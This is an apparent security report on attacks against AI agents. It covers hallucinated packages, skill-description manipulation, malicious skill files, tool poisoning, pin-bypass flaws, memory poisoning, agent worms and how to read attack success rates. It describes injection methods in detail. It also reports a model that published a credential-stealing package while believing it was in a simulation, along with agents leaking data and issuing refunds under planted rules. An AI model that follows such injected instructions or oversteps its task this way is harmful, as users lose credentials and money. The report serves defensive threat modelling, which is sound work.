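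Models sometimes generate the names of software packages that don't exist, which researchers call "package hallucination". The model predicts these names the same way it predicts the rest of the code, so they tend to look real. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how attackers can collect the fake names that popular models generate most often and register them in advance.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., USENIX Security 2025) is one of the foundational studies of packages invented by language models. According to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), it found that invented packages were widespread in Python and JavaScript, and that the rate depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

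*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives newer figures for eight models. The researchers checked every package name the models recommended against a snapshot of the registry. For Python, 24.7% of the names didn't exist. Counting modules that come with Python, which the registry doesn't list, as nonexistent would have raised the figure to 32.3%, so rates from studies that treat those modules differently aren't directly comparable. The average probably overstates the problem for the much larger models in commercial agents, because the eight include some very small ones. One with about 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half the names it produced. Giving the models retrieved reference material reduced the Python rate to 11.5%.

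A package name invented by a model becomes more dangerous once it appears in instructions that agents follow. The security company Aikido found skill files with instructions for agents to run an npm package called react-codeshift. The package did not exist, and its name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The instruction had spread to 237 code repositories. Aikido's researcher registered the name before an attacker did, and saw real attempts to download the package. Any agent that followed one of these files would request the package, even if no model invented the name again.

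An incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 suggests how quickly a new package can reach computers. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recounts that Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions mentioning a nonexistent Python package during a security test. Believing that it was still in a simulation, the model created the package, added code to steal credentials and published it on the real PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was a security company's scanner, so the number doesn't show how many people or agents would have installed the package for ordinary work.

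The clerk's exposure here is small because her weekly task doesn't require the agent to install a package. It would grow if following the spreadsheet skill's instructions or running its scripts installed one, which is a reason to read both.

### Descriptions written to win the agent's choice

Attackers can also try to get agents to choose their components over legitimate ones. Each skill has a SKILL.md file containing its name, a description and detailed instructions. The agent usually sees only the name and description at first, and loads the rest if the skill seems relevant. Registries may also use the file's text to rank search results. Whoever writes the file therefore has some influence over whether people find the skill and whether agents use it.

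Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) measured both effects in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*. They downloaded 100 skills from ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills that MITRE's investigation called ClawdHub. These were the top 20 skills in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. They changed only the text of each skill's SKILL.md, not its code.

The first experiment concerned search. Many registries use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The registry can then score how closely each skill matches a query. Saha and colleagues added about 20 tokens to each file, choosing them to raise its score for a query such as "email" or "tax". They counted a win whenever

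R(altered skill, query) > R(original skill, query)

where R is the score. Against an OpenAI embedding model, the altered version won 86% of the time, with an average increase in score of 16.4%. This is the "pairwise win rate" in the paper's abstract. It compares each skill with its own original, so it doesn't mean that an attacker's skill would beat 86% of its competitors.

The ranking results are closer to what an attacker would care about. When the researchers ranked each altered skill against the top 20 in its category, it reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. A skill with no advantage would reach the top ten about half the time and the top three about 15% of the time, so the top-three result is further above chance. When the researchers used the same method to choose the text on a different embedding model, the skills reached the top ten in only about 50% of cases,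 roughly what chance would give. An attacker who can't test against the registry's own search therefore gains much less.

Real registries may also reward popularity. Saha and colleagues copied the form of ClawHub's ranking:

score = word match + embedding similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Altered skills with 579 downloads, the average, beat the baseline in 74% of cases. In a separate test on newly published skills, altered skills won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, once download counts had begun to matter. Well-chosen text therefore helps most when a skill is new.

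An attacker may also be able to fake download counts. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues* summarises research in which Orca Security found that anyone could inflate install counts in one skill marketplace without logging in. The company also found that a skill could override another with the same name without alerting the user, so an attacker who can do this doesn't need their skill to be chosen over others.

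Saha and colleagues' second experiment tested how a skill's description affects whether an agent chooses that skill. They added one sentence to the description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to prefer it, claimed that it was actively maintained, or claimed that it was trustworthy. The agent then chose between the original and altered versions for a realistic task. With 100 skills, four kinds of sentence and five tasks per skill, there were 2,000 trials for each of four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B).

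The agents chose the altered version 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Exaggeration and directions to prefer the skill had the strongest effects. The two versions differed only in that sentence, so the experiment shows that wording can decide a close choice, but not that it would make an agent pass over a clearly better tool. The altered skills were also harmless, so the 77.6% doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed in causing financial loss or stealing data.

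The clerk has only one spreadsheet skill, so her agent doesn't have to choose between skills. If a colleague later adds a general "office documents" skill to her laptop, the agent could select it for the payments spreadsheet based on its description, without anyone having decided that the agent should use it.

### Instructions that do harm without malicious code

Once the agent loads a skill, it reads the file as guidance, so it is more likely to follow instructions there than on a web page. A model may have learned to ignore commands in a supplier's website, but the clerk installed the skill so that her agent would follow it. The Hacker News (2026) describes a skill's instructions as having roughly the authority of a user's prompt. A skill could tell the agent to send a copy of the supplier list to an outside address as a "backup", and a reviewer who checked only the scripts would miss this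 instruction.

The same applies to the tool descriptions from an MCP server, which stay in the context even while the agent uses other tools. Security researchers call this attack tool poisoning.

In *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), Yang and colleagues gave two coding agents 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of cases on Gemini CLI, Google's agent, and in 71.6% to 74.0% on Qwen Code. Google has deprecated Gemini CLI, and the figures may not apply to other agents. Both agents' rates are far higher than most success rates for attacks through text on web pages. This may be partly because skills have more authority than web text, but the studies used different agents and attacks, so comparing their rates can't show whether that is the cause.

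Ox Security, a security vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components (npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills) between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 26% of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 44% contained instructions to send data out, but none ran code during installation or loading. Among the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code during installation or loading.

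These percentages describe only the components that Ox had already flagged, so the 26% can't be used to estimate how likely a randomly chosen skill is to contain an injection. They do support the narrower point that a check for suspicious installation code would have missed every flagged skill.

Reviewers can also miss harm that arises only when an agent uses several skills together. Suppose one skill saves a copy of the supplier list to a shared folder, and another publishes whatever is in that folder. Each could pass as an ordinary convenience. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) collects 213 working attacks of this type, built from ClawHub skills, with an average of 3.25 skills per attack. Three experts checked every case, and the researchers kept only those where all three agreed that undoing any one of the changes would stop the harm. The researchers started from attacks that had succeeded,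 so the collection shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

Permissions make these attacks worse. Red Hat (2026) examined Claude Code plugins, which can bundle skills, commands, scripts and MCP servers. A skill may invoke a command that calls a script that contacts a server, and each inherits all of the user's permissions. The user approved the installation but none of these steps individually.

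Attackers have also used malicious code to give instructions to an agent already on the computer. Pillar Security, another vendor, describes a campaign in which an automated attacker stole credentials for a software marketplace and published a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension started whichever major coding agents it could, including Claude, Codex and Copilot, in their most permissive mode, and prompted them to collect and send out login keys. The extension could already run code on the computer, but it could use the agents as a ready-made way to search for valuable files. Companies should remove agents they no longer use, because other software may still be able to start them.

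### Components that change after review

A review covers only one version, as it was on the day of the review. In June 2026, the security company AIR showed how little protection that can give, using a harmless test skill called brand-landingpage, whose stated purpose was to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub skill collection with about 36,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

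According to The Hacker News, all the scanners that AIR tried marked the skill safe. The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent the agent to an outside website for installation instructions. AIR owned the site, though the site's name suggested that it was Google's. At first the site led to the genuine documentation. After people installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

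AIR says that about 26,000 agents ran the skill, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed the number, and AIR was launching a managed marketplace for skills at the time. The method is better established. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission on GitHub and examined the file, which was still available in late September. He found that only the address was wrong. The instructions told the agent to trust the documentation over its own memory and to handle the installation without troubling the user, which would be good practice in an honest skill for a new tool.

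Criminals have used the same patience on a larger scale. In August 2026, Zenity Labs presented research on skills.sh, a public registry run by the web company Vercel, where attackers had cloned real skills under similar names and left the copies harmless while installs accumulated. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, on 11 July the attackers added malicious code to one family of skills that imitated those for an AI tool called Paperclip. By 2 August, the family had more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the altered skills directed agents to collect login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them to the attackers.

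The 1.7 million figure counts installs, not victims. Zenity stresses that one user can account for many installs, and the total includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. A later update could have made a clean copy malicious, but the total doesn't show how often that happened. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported. Removing a skill from a registry doesn't delete installed copies, so users still had to delete those themselves.

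Many components are malicious from the start, though. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security found that 82%, apparently of flagged MCP servers, were malicious in the first version it observed. A company that compared new versions of those servers with old ones would have had no clean version to start from. Ox may have missed earlier, clean versions, so the 82% could overstate how many were malicious from the start.

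### When a pinned version isn't the one that runs

Companies usually protect against later changes by pinning, which means recording the exact version they reviewed and refusing any other. Marketplaces for coding agents often pin a plugin to a commit, which is a snapshot of its code in the version-control program Git. Each commit's identifier is a hash, so different code should have a different identifier.

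In September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that defeated this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that the agents asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. In Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, someone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git handles branch names to make the agent run different code while the pin appeared intact. Gemini CLI had a related flaw in how it fetched commits.

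Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace pinned a newer version, the attack could reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without their clicking anything. This could happen even if they had chosen a reviewed plugin from a marketplace they trusted.

AIR built working attacks in May and reported the flaw to the developers in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0, but Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI and directed users to a newer product. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that, according to GitHub, its site forbids branch names that imitate commit identifiers. AIR answered that Copilot can also use repositories on other sites, some of which allow such names.

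The attacker still needs control of a plugin's repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and waiting or by taking over someone else's. AIR claims that takeovers are common, and says it found 925 skills hijacked from their original maintainers, reaching 134,000 agents. The company calls the whole chain "proven end to end", but its evidence for takeovers and its attacks on pinning came from separate research, and the attacks were demonstrations. The research shows that criminals could combine the two, but provides no evidence that anyone had done so.

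A pinned component can also change with no attacker involved. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the network-security company Corelight found an MCP server on an administrator's workstation that had run with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. The server's unchanged settings named one exact release, but the program that launched it did not use the developers' list of approved dependencies and downloaded the current versions each time it rebuilt the server's environment. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including one that handled encryption.

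These changes were ordinary updates, but a malicious one would have arrived the same way. Registries may remove a hijacked package within minutes or hours, so a company that installs a package once is unlikely to get the bad version. This server had rebuilt its environment every couple of days, which gave it more chances to install one. The potential damage was also large. In a week, the MCP servers on that workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

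Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended way of installing 23 of them had a similar problem. It chose the servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, so the share may differ elsewhere. It then installed five servers from fixed lists of dependencies and started them directly. Their packages did not change in 457 starts over the next two weeks.

The clerk's IT department could face the same problem with her accounting server. The department could know which release she uses but not what code ran last Friday, because the release number doesn't cover the packages installed on her laptop. To find out, it would need to compare those packages with the list it approved.

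### What the registry counts measure

Several security vendors have tried to count the malicious skills in public registries. Their figures are self-reported, and each vendor defines a malicious skill differently.

In the best-known count, Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 335 of them had a "prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first, which was malware for stealing passwords and other data. The rest included skills with hidden backdoors and skills that stole the agent's own credentials. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700, so their share had fallen from 11.9% to under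 8%.

Airia's *Skills are the new supply chain. The marketplace is not ready* (2026) reports a broader count, in which 4,956 of 46,316 skills failed review because they contained malware or published their own login details. The published login details are largely mistakes by honest developers, and although they can help an attacker, they don't make a skill malicious.

Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* describes a scanner that combines language-model judges with fixed rules to look for both malicious and vulnerable skills. Saha and colleagues cite Snyk's finding that 13.4% of the skills it audited had critical issues. By contrast, Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed only 157 as malicious.

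| Source of the count | Result | Out of | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first scan | 341 (11.9%) | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Malicious skills, mostly ones that led people to install malware |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 (under 8%) | More than 10,700 ClawHub skills | Malicious skills |
| Unit 42, citing Bitdefender | About 17% | Skills Bitdefender analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks | Malicious payloads |
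| Airia | 4,956 (10.7%) | 46,316 skills from ClawHub and GitHub | Malware or exposed credentials |
| Snyk | 13.4% | Audited skills from ClawHub and skills.sh | At least one critical issue |
| Analysis cited by Trent | 157 (about 0.16%) | Nearly 100,000 skills | Confirmed malicious |
| Ox Security, in Infosecurity Magazine | 26% | Flagged skills only | Prompt injection or tool poisoning |

Airia, Snyk and Koi's first scan produced similar results but measured different things, so their results don't confirm one another. The much lower figure of 0.16% doesn't disprove them, because it counts only confirmed cases in a much larger set of skills, which may come from registries where attackers were less active.

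A few attackers can also account for most of the malicious skills in a count. Nearly all of the 341 malicious skills that Koi first reported used the same trick to install the same malware, and Trent reports that one group was behind more than half of the 157 confirmed cases. The malicious share of a registry can therefore jump when one group uploads a batch of skills and drop when the registry's staff delete them, so a figure from February 2026 is a poor guide to the risk in November.

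These percentages don't give the chance that the clerk's spreadsheet skill is malicious, because she wouldn't have picked it at random and attackers don't choose which skills to imitate at random. Koi's list includes fake tools for Gmail and Google Sheets, and its February update adds fake PDF tools, all of which a finance clerk might look for. She might also have chosen a skill because it was popular, but popularity doesn't show that a skill is safe. AIR borrowed another project's stars, and the skills.sh attackers waited until their installs had built up. Her company would learn more by checking who publishes the skill, which outside addresses it sends the agent to, and whether it has changed since she installed it.

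## Attacks through instruction files and memory

A company can usually find out who published a malicious skill, but it may not be able to trace the source of a line in the agent's memory. If the clerk's agent retrieves a false supplier note three months after saving it, the invoice it came from is no longer in the context, and the note looks like something the clerk told the agent. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker got OpenClaw to add a made-up rule to its memory, and the rule still affected the agent in a later session. The paper warns that such an attack is hard to attribute once the original text is gone.

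Storage also lets an attacker plant instructions in one session that cause harm in a later one. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested malicious documents on Claude Code running Qwen3-Max. The documents caused a leak in only 6.4% of the sessions in which the agent first read them, but the rules they planted caused a leak in 70.0% of tests in later sessions. Testing only the first session would have made this agent look fairly safe.

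### Four kinds of stored text

An attacker's options depend on who can write to a store and what brings its contents back into the context.

| Stored text | Who writes it | What brings it back | The clerk's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | The user, IT staff or a project's contributors, and sometimes the agent | The start of a session | Her standing instructions for payments |
| Saved memories | The agent, based on what it has read | The start of a session, or a request that seems related | The supplier notes |
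| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to the collection | A search for similar text | A shared folder of supplier contracts |
| Past transcripts | The harness, which records what the agent read and did | The user resuming a session, or a search for similar tasks | A record of last Friday's payments |

Instruction files are the most powerful of the four because the agent is supposed to obey them. The clerk keeps her file on her own laptop, but programmers often keep theirs with a project's code. Anyone who gets a change accepted into such a project can therefore instruct every contributor's agent. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) cites 2025 research that attacked the coding agents Cursor and GitHub Copilot through instruction files.

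*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes rules saved in memory from malicious content in the databases and documents that an agent searches. Harnesses also differ in how they load memory. OpenClaw loads its memory and instruction files at the start of every session, so a false memory there doesn't need to look relevant to the user's request. In Claude Code, a model chooses up to five memory files, so a false memory has to look relevant to be chosen.

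### Poisoned collections and shared records

The early experiments gave attackers a lot of access. In *PoisonedRAG*, they could add texts to the collection that the system searched. In AgentPoison, another 2024 attack, they could write directly to the agent's memory, and the planted records took effect when a user's request contained a trigger they had chosen. Jiang and colleagues say that AgentPoison succeeded more than 80% of the time, but they misreported the *PoisonedRAG* results, so anyone building a threat model should take AgentPoison's success rate from the original paper. An attacker who could write directly to the clerk's supplier notes would have little use for a trigger, since they could change an account number instead.

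Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed the direct access. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents that save past requests along with the reasoning they produced for each. When a new request q arrives, the agent finds the k most similar records and places them before it:

input = (q₁, R₁), (q₂, R₂), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q

Here q₁ is an earlier request and R₁ is the agent's reasoning about it. The records serve as worked examples, and the model tends to reason the same way about the new request. The attacker therefore needs to plant a bad example rather than a command.

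One of the agents looked up patients' records. The attacker, an ordinary user, asked about patient A and added a claim that A's data was now stored under patient B. The agent used this claim in its reasoning and saved the exchange to memory. The attacker then repeated the request with less and less of the added text, until memory held ordinary-looking questions about A paired with reasoning that led to B. When another user asked about A, the agent retrieved these examples and looked up B instead.

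The MINJA attack got its records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the attacker's reasoning for 76.8% of the later requests it targeted. The second figure is an average of results ranging from 57.0% for the patient lookups to 98.9% for an online shopping agent. The agents in the main tests ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

The memory was also unusually easy to poison. All users shared it, it started with four records or none, and it received only 30 to 50 unrelated requests from ordinary users during each main test. In a further test on patient lookups, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 ordinary requests to 31.1% with 100. The rate stayed above 80% on the shopping agent and a second medical dataset, so a fuller memory doesn't always weaken the attack.

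The clerk's supplier notes belong to her alone, so a stranger couldn't use MINJA against them. But if the finance department gave all its agents a shared memory, any colleague, or a fraudster who took over a colleague's account, could plant a record that affected her payments.

### Planting a memory through a document

A fraudster who sends invoices has less access than any of these attackers, and Huang and colleagues tested a similar case. Their attacker publishes a document but never communicates with the agent or sees its output. Besides ordinary content, the document contains a request to remember a rule, such as inviting an outside account to every new calendar event. A user gives the document to the agent and asks a question about it. In a later session, the user asks the agent to create an event, and the researchers check whether it invites the outside account.

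The researchers combined 30 quiz questions with four such rules, for email, calendars, shared documents and online forms. They saved each combination as plain text, a PDF and an image, making 360 documents. They tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, each with two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-Max, so the Claude Code results don't show how Anthropic's own models would behave. The tests used the products' real memory but simulated the mailbox, calendar and other services.

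Claude Code saved the malicious rule in 66.9% of tests and OpenClaw in 73.7%. In later sessions, the attack succeeded in 81.7% of tests on Claude Code and 55.5% on OpenClaw. The later tests seem to have started with the rule already in memory, because otherwise Claude Code would have leaked data more often than it saved the rule. If so, the chance that a malicious document eventually causes a leak is the product of the two rates, roughly 55% for Claude Code and 41% for OpenClaw. That is still high for an attack that only requires publishing a file.

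The agents saved the rule from plain text in more than 90% of tests, but from PDFs in 61.9% on Claude Code and 67.2% on OpenClaw, and from images in about half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because agents usually open PDFs and images through a tool, which makes the model more likely to treat the content as untrusted. The clerk would therefore take a greater risk by pasting an invoice's text into her request than by letting the agent open the PDF.

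Wording also affected Claude Code, which saved 83.0% of rules phrased as if the user were speaking, compared with 48.1% of those phrased impersonally. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the speaker partly by style.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether planted rules fade as the agent does other work. They report no consistent decline over five harmless tasks, but the success rate was lower at the end than at the start in all eight combinations of agent and rule. Most of the drops were small, though the rate for online forms on Claude Code fell from 86.7% to 50.0%. Five tasks is a short time compared with the months that a supplier note might last.

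In another test, the user's request included a reminder not to save rules from outside sources without confirmation. In the calendar tests, the reminder cut the share of PDFs that planted a rule to 6.7% on Claude Code and zero on OpenClaw, but plain text still planted one in most tests. A similar reminder in the later session had almost no effect once the rule was in memory, and both agents still invited the outsider about 97% of the time.

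### False memories on a live agent

Wang and colleagues tested a more realistic setup and assumed a more powerful attacker. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac connected to real Gmail accounts and to the payment service Stripe in test mode. The attacker tried to cause 12 kinds of harm, including issuing refunds and emailing out a passport scan. The attacker could plant false entries by directly telling the agent to update its files, which a stranger who sends an invoice can't do. The attacker could also get a malicious skill installed.

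Without poisoning, the agent carried out the harmful actions in 24.6% of tests on average. Poisoning raised this to between 64% and 74%, depending on whether the attacker used instruction files, skills or false information. The 74.4% rate for false information combines entries in the memory file with claims made earlier in the same conversation, which don't persist. Each made up half the cases, and the rate for the memory file alone works out at about 79%.

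The next table shows how often the agent accepted a false entry. It also shows how often the agent went on to do harm in separate tests where the researchers inserted the entry themselves.

| Model | Harm without poisoning | Accepted a false memory | Harm once in memory | Accepted a change to an instruction file | Harm once in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
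| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 96.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 65.4% | 60.8% |

Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, mainly because it rejected more entries. Once a false memory was stored, it still led to harm in 80% of tests. Newer models may do better, but the difference between how often they accept false memories and how often stored ones lead to harm would still be worth measuring.

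Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The results therefore show how well a false entry can make a dangerous action look routine. In one case, the agent normally asked before refunding a batch of customers. After the attacker added a memory that the user regularly made such refunds, the agent responded to a request for the usual refunds by issuing them without asking. A note that a supplier often changes banks could similarly lead the clerk's agent to make payments without asking.

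An instruction file can also change whom the agent trusts. In a study by Wang and colleagues, the attacker edited the user's profile to list a web address as the place for backups. When the user asked the agent to back up some login details, it sent them to the attacker. The agent still treated the details as sensitive, but it treated the destination as approved. This kind of entry is harder to check than a false fact. The clerk's company could check a supposed history of refunds against its accounts, but no outside record shows which backup address a user prefers.

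The models accepted every legitimate update in the tests and 87.0% of the malicious ones. When Wang and colleagues told the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its files, acceptance of malicious updates fell to 5.0%, but acceptance of legitimate updates also fell, to 13.2% or less on every model.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

Microsoft (2026) found real businesses trying to plant memories in AI assistants. Some websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some of these links also arrived by email.

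The request arrives as the user's own message, so this method doesn't depend on the model confusing a web page with its user. Training the model to rank users above web pages gives it no basis for rejecting the request.

In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools for generating the buttons, whose makers advertise them as a way to increase a site's presence in AI memory.

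These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. Microsoft also sells the products whose data it used. Its search of links in email would miss buttons that companies put only on their websites. The findings are good evidence that companies want to influence assistants' memories, but weak evidence that they have succeeded.

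The clerk's suppliers have the same commercial motive. A supplier that wanted faster payment might try to get her agent to remember it as reliable, without intending to steal anything. If a fraudster later sent a false invoice in that supplier's name, that memory could make the agent less careful. Microsoft describes a similar risk for websites with comment sections, where an assistant that trusts the site may also trust strangers' comments.

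### Attackers already on the computer

Malicious code already running on the clerk's laptop can edit the agent's files directly, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade a model to save anything. The code can also give the agent instructions. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool. The packages ran AI tools already installed on victims' computers and prompted them to look for files worth stealing. The malicious VS Code extension that Pillar Security described used victims' installed agents in much the same way.

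An agent saves such an attacker some effort. The attacker can describe what would be valuable instead of writing a search for every kind of file, and the agent can judge which documents match. The agent may also be connected to services that the attacker hasn't broken into. On the clerk's laptop, it could read her email and query the accounting server through existing connections. Security software may have trouble distinguishing the attack from the agent's normal activity.

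Ordinary malware could do most of this without the agent. It runs under the same account, so it can read the same files and often steal the saved logins for the same services. It is also more dependable, because the agent might refuse or might not be signed in.

Wang and colleagues' tests of malicious skills show that the model's judgement matters little once an attacker can run code. When the harmful instructions were in a skill's text, Claude Opus 4.6 carried them out in 3.3% of tests. When the harmful action was in a script that the skill ran, the attack succeeded every time, because the script did the damage without the model's agreement. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the script first and refused to run it, but script attacks still succeeded in 77.1% of tests.

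A threat model should therefore treat this attacker as someone who has taken over the computer, and should not rely on the agent's resistance to injection. The agent also complicates the clean-up. If the malware added a line to the clerk's standing instructions, that line would remain after the malware was removed. A virus scanner would be unlikely to flag it, because it is ordinary text in a file that is supposed to be there.

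### Spread from one agent to another

Stored text can also let an attack spread, in what Jiang and colleagues call the Viral Agent Loop. The best-known demonstration is Morris II, a 2024 experiment with email assistants in a test environment. The assistants stored incoming messages and drew on them when writing replies. A malicious message caused an assistant to copy the message into a reply, which carried it to the next assistant.

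The attack keeps spreading only if each assistant retrieves the message while writing a reply and copies the malicious part well enough for it to keep working. A person who reviews outgoing messages can stop the spread, and so can a harness that prevents agents from sending anything on their own.

Newer memory experiments test parts of this chain. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a saved rule about calendar events led Claude Code to invite the outsider in 96.7% of later sessions and led OpenClaw to do so in 87.8%. An agent can therefore keep following a planted rule about what it sends to other people. But the researchers didn't test whether a second agent would pick up the rule, and adding one address is easier than reproducing a full set of instructions. Wang and colleagues cite 2026 research on memory injections that reinforce themselves. Self-reinforcement would help an attack survive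 in one agent but wouldn't spread it to others.

Whether an attack grows also depends on how many agents read each one's output. As with a disease, each affected agent must on average affect more than one other:

new agents affected = agents that read the output × chance that each one is affected

If three other agents read what an affected agent writes, and each has a 40% chance of being affected, an average of 1.2 will be affected and the attack can grow. If only one agent reads it, the average can't exceed one. Only the purchasing agent reads the clerk's spreadsheet, so a malicious remark could keep passing between the purchasing agent and the clerk's agent, but it wouldn't spread through the company unless more agents used the same records.

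An attack on a shared memory can reach many people without copying itself. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, the attacker planted records once, and the agent could retrieve them for any user who asked about the same patient. A company that plans to give its agents a shared memory should probably address this risk before the risk of worms.

Morris II is evidence that an attack can spread from one assistant to another in a laboratory, under conditions the researchers chose. The attempts Microsoft found occurred in ordinary use, but they didn't spread this way, because each relied on a person to click a link.

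## Estimating how likely and how harmful an attack is

Nobody has measured the chance that an attack on the clerk's agent will succeed. Her company can use a published success rate as one input to its own estimate, once it works out what the rate measured.

### Reading a published success rate

Five questions help to decide whether a rate applies to another agent:

- How many attempts did the attacker get at each target?
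- Did the researchers design the attacks for the system they tested, or reuse old ones?
- Did the test include the product's safeguards?
- What counted as a success?
- How similar are the test's tools and tasks to one's own?

The number of attempts alone can make a weak attack look strong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreaking methods. The first method had 392 tries at each harmful request and the second had one. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

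1 − (1 − p)^K

Even if each try has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 392 tries will succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to an old model, Llama 2 7B, without a jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times, using a setting that made the answers more random, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

Tests that use old attacks tend to underestimate how vulnerable a new model is. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. When the agency's AI testing centre wrote new attacks for the upgraded model, the success rate rose sharply. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a similar result for 12 published defences. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but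 adaptive attacks, which the researchers revised in response to each defence, succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

Safeguards can change an attack's success rate severalfold. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.0% of attempts when the model ran in Codex with full access, and in 5.8% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Anthropic competes with OpenAI. The test also left out the safeguards in OpenAI's own browser extension, so neither figure describes every way of running the model.

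The definition of success matters just as much. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Its headline rate was 8.5% because the rules usually also required the attack to stay hidden from the user, and only about half of those attempts did. If the clerk seldom reads her agent's summaries, the 16% figure is the relevant one.

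Whoever or whatever judges the attempts also makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship as:

measured rate = (share of real successes detected × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − true rate))

Suppose 0.5% of attacks succeed, and the judge detects 90% of those successes but wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured success rate would be about 1.4%, and most of the reported successes would be false alarms. A small difference between two low rates may therefore be due more to the judge's errors than to differences between the agents.

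Similarity is the hardest of the five to establish. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* and looked closely at 22 that had tested attacks and released their materials. Most of the evidence came from single agents, and less of it covered long-running tasks or persistent attacks. The clerk's agent keeps notes for months and shares a spreadsheet with another agent, so its unusual features are the ones with the least evidence.

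### Two hundred hostile emails

Suppose the clerk's agent reads 200 hostile emails, and each has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others. Both numbers are invented. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

The expected number of successes is one. A rate that sounds negligible for a single email is serious for a busy mailbox.

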